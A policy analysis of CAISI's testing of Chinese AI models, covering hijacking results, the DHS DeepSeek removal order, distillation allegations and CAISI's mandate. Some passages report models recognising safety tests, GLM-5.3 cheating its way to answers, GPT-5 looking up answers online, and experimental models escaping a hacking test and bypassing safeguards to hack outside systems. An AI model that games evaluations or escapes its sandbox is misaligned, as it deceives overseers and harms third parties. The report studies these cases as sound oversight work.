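| Report | Ability | Cost | Downloads | Hijacking | Refusals | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
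| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | hacking only | no | no | no | hacking only | no |

Both of CAISI's 2025 reports discuss censorship, but none of its three 2026 reports do. The GLM-5.2 report has several pages on refusals of hacking and biology requests. CAISI now seems to regard criminal misuse as more urgent than propaganda.

CAISI's published scores don't show whether V4 Pro repeats Beijing's positions more or less often than R1-0528 did, or whether it is as easy to hijack as its predecessors. A buyer can compare V4 Pro with GLM-5.2 on ability, but has a price comparison only for V4 Pro. The low rates for Kimi K2 Thinking in English don't show how Kimi K3 behaves, since a developer can change this behaviour between releases.

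### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, looked for it in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The laboratory used a test, originally developed by Anthropic, that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or intends to shut it down.

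Within a few months, the Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognised it almost 80% of the time. V4 Pro's written reasoning described the scenario as probably fictional. Neo Research attributed the rise to the models' greater general ability, so it does not necessarily mean that the developers were trying to deceive testers. Its founder, Clement Neo, warned that if models recognise tests, a developer's tests might not show how a model behaves once people use it.

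This affects some of CAISI's results more than others. A model cannot solve a mathematics problem or break into a program just by noticing that it is being tested. It could do worse on purpose, but none of the published assessments reports that a Chinese model did so. The ability scores are therefore fairly safe from this problem, but cheating could still distort them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating.

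Tests of refusals and hijacking are different, because a model can pass them just by behaving well. A capable model may recognize a simulated inbox with invented colleagues and a suspicious instruction as a test. If GLM-5.2 ignored the instruction for that reason, it might obey a similar one in a real ministry's inbox. Nobody has shown that this happened. Neo Research studied threats to a model's goals, not hidden instructions in email. A model can also ignore a hostile instruction because its developer trained it to.

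The problem affects American models at least as much, so it is no reason to discount only the Chinese results, but it does make comparisons over time less reliable. Chinese models rarely recognised tests in 2025, when R1-0528 followed malicious instructions, but often did by 2026, when GLM-5.2 resisted such instructions. Part of the improvement could therefore come from better test recognition rather than better security.

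CAISI can check for this more easily with Chinese models than with closed American ones. It runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, so it can read everything the model writes before it acts and count how often it mentions a test. It could also compare the runs that mention a test with those that don't. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A ministry would get better evidence by planting a harmless instruction in its own real documents and watching what the model does.

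## How did testing relate to American restrictions?

There is little sign that CAISI's tests influenced American restrictions on Chinese AI. The first bans came months before CAISI published anything about DeepSeek. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek in July 2026, it mainly cited where the company stores user data and which country's laws apply there, as Japan's privacy regulator had. A congressional report of November 2026 makes the clearest use of CAISI's results, but the report does not itself impose any restrictions.

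| Date | Measure | Reasons or evidence given | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Navy, NASA and Commerce Department limits on staff use | Data security, existing rules on public AI tools | None, no test published yet |
| February 2025 | Virginia's ban on state devices and networks | Chinese access to data, outside security studies | None, no test published yet |
| April 2025 | House Select Committee report | Spying, copying, censorship, evasion of chip controls | None, no test published yet |
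| July 2026 | DHS removal order | Chinese access to data, flaws in the app, possible malware | None in the sources known to be cited |
| September 2026 | Advisory by three security agencies | Copying of American models' answers | Not among the authors |
| November 2026 | House committees' report | Company documents, classified briefings, published research | Cited on hacking |

### Bans before the first test

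The Navy later explained that its January 2025 warning applied existing limits on publicly accessible generative AI in official work, which also covered ChatGPT, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The warning was therefore not really aimed at China. Japanese ministries had a similar rule. Such a rule depends on the type of service, so nobody needs to test a model to apply it.

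NASA and the Commerce Department also told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek. Commerce did so about half a year before CAISI, which is part of the department, reported its test results on the product. An employer does not need to test a model's coding ability to decide that staff should not send files to servers in China.

At the same time, state executive branches led the response in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

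Virginia's governor did cite tests, though not the government's. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* records that he pointed to studies that had found unencrypted data transmission, vulnerability to jailbreaking and a failure to block harmful prompts. CAISI measured the last two that September and added a comparison with American models under the same conditions. Without that comparison, a governor could know that DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak but not whether the alternatives were any better.

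Benchmarks cannot test most of the charges in the House Select Committee's April 2025 report. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, has said the investigation shows that DeepSeek is a tool for the Chinese Communist Party to spy, steal and get around export controls on chips. CAISI's later tests support the committee's separate charge of censorship, but they don't show who reads DeepSeek's user data or how the company got its processors.

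### Bills that go by origin

Members of Congress have tried to bar Chinese AI from agencies through legislation. One Senate bill would give the White House budget office 60 days after enactment to write standards for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. Its definition of DeepSeek, given in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. It is less clear that this definition would cover a copy of R1 that an agency runs on its own server.

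The No Adversarial AI Act is much broader. A bipartisan group introduced it in June 2025, and it includes exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that assesses suppliers, would have 60 days to list AI that a foreign adversary produced or developed. The budget office would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. According to Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, a product can come off the list if its owner certifies that it does not come from an adversary and the council reviews the claim.

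That procedure does not consider test results, so a Chinese model would stay on the list even if it resisted every hijacking attack, and an American model would not be added however weak its defenses. Supporters can reply that the maker's identity is a safer guide because no test rules out a hidden backdoor. But the case for the bill then rests on distrust of the supplier, and better CAISI scores could not weaken it.

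Neither bill appears to have passed. On 19 October, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar still said the No Adversarial AI Act would take effect "if passed". News reports at the time described the DHS order as extending restrictions to civilian agencies, which implies that the Senate bill had not become law either. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

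Congress passed one narrower measure, a December 2025 law that targeted the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated 24 July 2026. The public learned of it almost three months later, when DHS released a notice on 19 October. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed the notice the next day as document 2026-21447.

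The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Someone inside or outside the federal government first refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council as a possible security risk. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend excluding or removing the product. DHS then decides whether to issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department decides for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) notes that a supplier has limited recourse after an order is issued. The first order under the law came in 2025.

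DHS told civilian agencies to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products from agency systems. The purchasing ban also covers lists of approved products and online marketplaces.

The order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose a benefits agency has bought a program that summarises letters from the public, and the American vendor built it on R1 but runs it on American servers. The agency must remove the program or ask for an exception. If the vendor rebuilt it on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, the order would no longer apply.

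Finding such products may be the hardest part. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party uses as a major tracking problem. An agency can block an app by its name or web address, but it may have to ask every software vendor which model its product uses.

DHS exempted national security systems and systems for compartmented intelligence. The December 2025 law addresses intelligence officers' systems, and the other two authorities can issue their own orders, so the exemption does not mean that these officers may use DeepSeek.

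An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification". It can argue that removal would damage a critical function or that the national interest requires an exception, and it can propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on each request. According to TechSpot, agencies can also use the procedure to ask for more time.

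The deadline in the notice is unclear. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice was published. Agencies may have received the order in July, but a vendor that first read about it in the Federal Register would have been too late to help its customer prepare a request.

### Data or test results?

DHS's main reasons closely resemble the two facts that Japan's privacy regulator published in February 2025: DeepSeek's servers are in China, and Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems. DHS went further, warning that DeepSeek's hosted service may track users and identify their devices, and that prompts from officials or contractors could yield useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes.

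It also gave two technical reasons: published research had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Bot Mutiny names DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by the House select committee, and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure among the sources in the footnotes. None of these three is a CAISI evaluation.

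CAISI could still have contributed out of public view. Bot Mutiny does not list every footnote, and DHS acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", some of which may be secret. The 2018 law also gives the Commerce Department, including NIST, a seat on the council. CAISI's parent agency could therefore have shown the council the test results, but it is not known whether it did.

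The data argument justifies removing the app, but it is a much weaker reason to remove the benefits agency's letter program, because a copy of R1 on American servers sends nothing to DeepSeek. DHS needed evidence about the model's behaviour to justify that part of the order, but its published reason is only that the models "may" contain something harmful.

CAISI's 2025 hijacking results were more specific evidence, and they matter for any program that reads mail from unknown senders. But relying on them would have been awkward, because CAISI's open-weight American reference model may have been no safer against hijacking than DeepSeek's best, and CAISI had published no hijacking results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rule based on hijacking would logically set a standard for every model, whereas the 2018 law allows the government to act against a supplier it does not trust.

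Added safeguards are another way to handle the data problem. The House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 because congressional data might reach unapproved cloud services, then announced in September 2025 that it would introduce Copilot with extra legal and data protections. A contract with DeepSeek could not protect data in the same way, since the company would remain subject to Chinese law. Running DeepSeek's weights on an approved American server could, but the order requires an agency to get an exception first.

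Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the order, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology, and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. DeepSeek did not immediately answer a request for comment from the Associated Press. Mao's objection is somewhat persuasive on the ban on locally run copies, for which DHS published little evidence, but less so on the hosted service, because DeepSeek discloses in its privacy policy where the data goes.

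Moolenaar welcomed the order and cited his own committee's investigation, not CAISI's tests. Some coverage, including *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026), connected the ban to American companies' accusations that Chinese rivals copy their models. An official advisory addressed this issue in September, but DHS had signed its order before the advisory came out and did not cite it.

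### The copying allegations

The accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The method is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek used it openly to make the six smaller models it released with R1, training existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers.

In a February 2026 memo to the Select Committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American capabilities, according to Mahmood's written testimony for a committee hearing that April. The Trump administration promised a crackdown soon afterwards.

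On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called this copying, known as distillation, the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies accepted distillation as a useful research technique but objected to its use for taking restricted capabilities from American companies.

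If "billions of tokens" meant five billion, the answers would cost $50,000 at the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5. They would equal about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek says it first trained V3. But developers use distilled answers mainly in later training, where a model can learn to reason or use tools from a comparatively small set of good examples. DeepSeek trained its six smaller models on about 800,000 examples. The quantity therefore makes the allegation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from copying.

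CAISI's published tests also cannot show whether Chinese developers copied answers from American models. A developer could reach the same score by copying, by better training methods, or by both, and a lag of several months behind American models is consistent with each explanation. The best evidence would be American companies' records of the suspicious accounts, together with signs that the answers those accounts received were in the Chinese training data.

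DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. In 2025 its researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model could contain text from other AI systems. The denial covers only R1, whereas the agencies accused six companies over nearly two years. R1-Zero's gains from reinforcement learning are some evidence of independent progress.

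The advisory warned American developers to protect their own models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). It did not prohibit anyone from using the accused companies' models. Protecting models is difficult because developers must pick unauthorised copying out of a vast number of legitimate requests, according to an analyst quoted by O'Brien in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The analyst thought it would help if American laboratories shared information, with the government's support.

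### The House committees' report of November 2026

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives.

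The committees found that low cost, the freedom to customise, and performance close to that of the best American models were driving adoption of Chinese models. They also conceded that the United States had no open-weight model competitive at the price and performance customers wanted. Companies give largely the same reasons. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

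The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. They said developers had taken these through fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries, and that American firms were also helping to supply training data for Chinese models. The security agencies' public figures show large-scale copying but not how much of the progress came from it, so they don't fully support the committees' conclusion. The committees may have seen stronger evidence in secret, as their report has a classified annex.

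The committees compare Chinese AI with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap, even after the House Intelligence Committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove because anyone can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

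The comparison works better for tracing than for dependence. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the developer ends support or Beijing bans exports. But it would lose access to later versions, and switching could be expensive if it has built its products around one family of models. The committees note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

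The committees' argument about hacking relied on findings about GLM-5.3 from Anthropic and from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The committees added that someone could strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also described breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

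These findings are a stronger argument for better defences than for bans on use. If every American agency and company deleted its Chinese models, a criminal could still download one and use it to attack them. The hijacking results, by contrast, concern danger to the organisation that runs the model. CAISI has published more about hacking than about hijacking in 2026, so its recent work is more useful to people who defend networks than to officials deciding which models to buy.

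The committees grouped their recommendations under five aims:

- build an American alternative
- know what is running
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction
- set durable rules and work with allies

The third group takes up about five pages and the last only about one. None of the headings mentions testing, but in one finding the committees warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That warning is a reason to fund more thorough tests, including tests for backdoors, but a legislator could also use it to justify a ban whatever the tests find.

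Defenders of open weights, such as Hartford, would object to that second use. Hartford's home test of network traffic cannot rule out hidden behaviour. A stronger argument for his side, supported by the committees' own finding about price, is that a company that gave up Chinese open-weight models would often have to accept a weaker model or pay for a closed one.

### What private companies may still do

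American companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, because the order applies only to civilian agencies' systems and purchases (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A delivery company, for example, can use DeepSeek's paid service, or download V4 Pro and run its customer chat on it. Either way, it would take on the risks that CAISI measured, and with the paid service it would also take on the data risk.

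Different rules apply when a company deals with government. A software firm cannot sell a DeepSeek-based product to a civilian agency unless the agency has an exception. State rules may also stop contractors from using DeepSeek on state equipment or networks.

By mid-June 2026, the Commerce Department had not put DeepSeek on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, is on the list. Listing mainly restricts exports of American technology to a company. It does not by itself forbid American firms to download weights the company has already published, so GLM-5.3 also remains available.

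In July, Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, relayed a report that the US government wanted to go further and restrict companies' use of Chinese AI, which more of them were adopting to cut costs. The House committees say Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would leave American companies with the versions they had already downloaded.

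## Is CAISI becoming a national-security assessor of rival models?

CAISI has moved some way towards that role since June 2025. Its mandate now names adversaries, and all six of the model assessments it published between September 2025 and September 2026 concern Chinese models. But it also tests American models in private and writes guidance that applies to models from any country, so assessing rivals is its most visible task but not clearly its main one. Since April 2026 the White House has also become more involved in running the centre, which could affect what the centre publishes about American and Chinese models.

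### The mandate before and after

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute to support the responsibilities that an October 2023 executive order assigned to the Department of Commerce, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024). The order concerned the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", wording that does not distinguish between American and foreign models.

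President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it six new tasks, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Two concern rivals directly. CAISI is to assess the "capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is also to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", including backdoors. A third, partly commercial task is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and help ensure "US dominance" of international AI standards.

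The AI Action Plan, which Trump published in July 2025, directs CAISI to study frontier models from the PRC and publish evaluations of them. NIST cited this directive when it released the DeepSeek results, so the first DeepSeek report was not simply the staff's own choice of project.

The institute was already working on national security under Biden. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Officials from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments worked with it to test advanced models for dangers such as hacking and biological or nuclear weapons. Lutnick complained in 2025 that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept this work. Under the new mandate, CAISI still tests commercial models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

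CAISI's remaining tasks would suit a general safety body. It is to write guidelines for making AI systems more secure, help industry develop voluntary standards, and sign testing agreements with developers. Under the Action Plan, it was also to work with leading American companies. The 2025 change added the work of assessing an adversary's AI and tracking international competition, and put less weight on risks outside national security, but most of the older work remained.

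### Chinese models in public, American models in private

CAISI's six published assessments cover DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and include American models only for comparison. In NIST's list of the centre's work, the four consecutive entries from May to September 2026 all concern Chinese models. CAISI's predecessor was more even-handed in public. In late 2024 it reported on a pre-release test of an American model that it had conducted with its British counterpart.

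Testing of American models has continued out of public view. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI evaluates developers' models before release, mainly for hacking and biological or chemical weapons risks. Google, Microsoft and xAI had such agreements before June 2026, according to a security executive quoted by CPO Magazine. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October.

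The secrecy is practical, because companies may not volunteer their models if they expect the government to publicize any flaws. Keeping results private also gives them time to repair a flaw before criminals learn of it. Chinese developers have no agreements with CAISI, so it can test their models only after release and has not promised them confidentiality. Its published results would therefore cover Chinese models more than American ones, even if staff divided their time equally between them.

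This explanation covers only models before release. CAISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 as an ordinary customer as soon as they go on sale, and publish a full report as it does for Chinese models. It has not done so for any recent American model. A ministry in Tokyo can use CAISI's reports to look up how GLM-5.2 handles hidden instructions in an email, but the reports cover American models only where CAISI used them for comparison.

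CAISI's focus on Chinese models could also reflect their popularity. Seven of the ten models most used on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. A safety body that picked widely used open-weight models would therefore test mostly Chinese ones. However, CAISI seems to pick models more by ability than by use, since it has published no separate assessment of Alibaba's Qwen, on which companies such as Airbnb rely. Either criterion could lead CAISI to test Chinese models without choosing them for their nationality.

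The strongest open-weight models and the strongest Chinese models are currently nearly the same, so CAISI's choice of models cannot show whether it tests them because they are open or because they are Chinese. If an American company released a leading open-weight model and CAISI gave it the same public treatment as GLM-5.3, that would suggest CAISI selects models for their openness. If CAISI tested the American model privately or not at all, national origin would be the better explanation.

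### From party narratives to hacking

The first DeepSeek report, in 2025, closely fitted the new mandate. CAISI measured price, downloads and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, as well as ability and security. Downloads matter more for safety than price does, because a flaw does more harm in a popular model.

In 2026 CAISI stopped covering censorship in its reports and concentrated on hacking, although its mandate still includes foreign influence. This change brings CAISI closer to general safety work, because an attack on a bank does the same damage whichever country trained the model. But hacking is also the part of safety work that matters most to national security.

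CAISI also does work that is not about particular models. NIST's list includes an initiative to help AI agents act securely on behalf of their users and work with one another, a paper on making the statistics of model tests more reliable, and a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. Roughly a third of the 16 items listed since the renaming concern Chinese models. This is a crude measure because some items may take far more work than others, but it does not suggest that the centre does little else.

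Two items from autumn 2026 are especially hard to reconcile with a narrow focus on China. One gives practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test models. American models had caused the best-known incidents of this kind. Hall recounts that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test that summer and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Another bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

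The other, NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. A tester might give one group of volunteers a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a task. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is relevant to a weakness in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, which counted a detailed but wrong answer about biology against the model as much as a useful one.

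### Who uses the results

Lutnick made political use of the first report on the day it came out. "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said in NIST's announcement, where he also promised continued American leadership. The scores support him on software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, but not on knowledge questions, where DeepSeek nearly matched the leading American models. CAISI's staff had written that they did not claim any model was superior. Lutnick's presentation of mixed results as a national victory is evidence of how the department wanted to use the centre rather than of how the staff ran the tests.

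Under the 2025 mandate, CAISI also coordinates with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the intelligence agencies and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at Commerce. Several of these departments had already joined TRAINS. The bureau's inclusion is more suggestive, because it could use a finding that Chinese models are catching up to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. But an official partnership does not show that anyone has acted on CAISI's findings, and DHS's published case for removing DeepSeek rested mainly on where the company stores user data.

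A presidential order of 2 June 2026 gave the intelligence agencies a larger part in testing advanced models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* creates a voluntary procedure for the most capable hackers among AI models, which it calls "covered frontier models":

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of hacking ability.
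2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can together choose which partners, such as operators of power grids, get the model early.

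The order rules out mandatory licensing and doesn't name CAISI. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of the officials the three leading agencies must consult. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing work, and Reuters says the centre has a role in the government's testing of models before deployment. But an intelligence agency makes the decision on the threshold.

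The order could move CAISI toward or away from a focus on rival models. Its 2025 mandate limits it to leading unclassified evaluations, so if the NSA takes over the classified work on American models, public reports on Chinese ones could become a larger share of CAISI's remaining work. But the order covers only hacking, so CAISI would still be an obvious place to test American models for biological and chemical risks, and it would have more time to work on standards.

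The administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had assessed them, according to several outlets cited by Japan Today. In October, Britain's AI minister announced that the country would keep its early access to American models after all. Washington tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with Britain in July, but for a time it wanted to assess American models first.

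Some uses of CAISI's results do not depend on treating China as a rival. American developers remain important users because they can fix the problems CAISI finds, and civilian purchasing officers may become users through CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration.

### Money, leadership and the White House

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The actual headcount could be higher if other agencies lend staff. The Associated Press calls the centre tiny and reports that people have left. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

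CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then changed its mind. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Associated Press reports that the department hired and fired him within days.

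According to MeriTalk, his replacement, Chris Fall, had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and led national-security work at the White House science office, but had also run the Energy Department's civilian Office of Science. His appointment fits either account of where the centre is heading. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that he resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) gives no reason for his departure. The acting director is Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST only in June and still holds that post.

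Biden's Commerce Department created the institute that became CAISI to carry out a presidential order, and Lutnick changed its name and tasks at Trump's direction. Neither step needed an act of Congress, so a future secretary could change the centre's mandate again, or close it, in the same way.

The White House has become more involved in managing the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it with him: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three senior CAISI officials were due to report to them under the plan that emerged in October, according to Reuters, citing The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally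 to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could have findings changed or played down to please the technology industry. That worry concerns American models more than Chinese ones, and the change of role would be different too, with the centre protecting domestic companies instead of testing them. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving the centre with the money to test more models but less freedom to say what it found.

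A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, sits above these arrangements. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Other leading members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). An intelligence chief therefore now coordinates federal AI policy as a whole, though this does not mean he directs CAISI's tests.

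The task force's first assignment covers risks that apply to American models as much as to Chinese ones. It adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until mid-February 2027 to finish, and commissioned a report on risk from the president's science advisers. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the advisers are to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models.

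### Can CAISI publish bad news?

CAISI's record on Chinese models is fairly reassuring. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro usually cost less than a comparable American model and that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. It had also published a review of its test logs showing that GPT-5 had looked up answers online. None of these findings helps a Commerce Secretary who wants to announce that American AI dominates. The reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out after Lutnick had invited the White House officials to help run the centre, so their involvement did not stop CAISI from reporting Chinese successes that spring and summer.

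CAISI has published less about American models, and no full report on a leading one. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its safety reports had stopped. Taken literally, the claim that CAISI stopped publishing is too broad, since it released its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and the draft on uplift on 24 November.

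That silence has at least three possible causes: the confidentiality developers expect, a shortage of staff, or reluctance to embarrass American companies. Outsiders can't easily tell which applies. It would help if CAISI regularly published how many American models it had tested, how many had serious flaws, and how many of those the developers then fixed. It could do this without naming a company or revealing a flaw. The figures would also show how the centre divides its effort between American and Chinese models, which its published assessments cannot.

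### Is testing rivals a safety task?

Governments would have reason to test Chinese models even without rivalry. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or keep the safeguards in place. Governments can't negotiate a fix with a developer that no longer controls the copies, but they can find out what the model can do and prepare for it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious users once capable models are freely available.

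A government tester could also fill gaps in others' research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in a 2026 report that the most rigorous studies of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon had left out Chinese systems. One study from February 2026 tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yet DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6%. The missing studies matter because high scores on written questions don't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The CNAS figures cited here are from a Chinese translation of the report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) ("Report by US hawks makes rare admission of losing on two fronts").

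This argument justifies testing any capable open-weight model, but not a mandate limited to adversaries or tests that measure only one government's propaganda. It also leaves out much of what makes an AI agent dangerous. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A bank needs guidance on those matters even if it never uses a Chinese model.

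The first drawback of focusing on rivals is a loss of credibility. Most readers of a CAISI report cannot repeat its private tests, so they have to trust CAISI. But CAISI is also the American AI industry's main contact in government and is supposed to defend that industry against foreign regulation. A company in Jakarta choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American model could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would be fair to a Chinese competitor. If the company dismissed CAISI's reports, it would also miss the accurate warnings, such as the 2025 results on agent hijacking.

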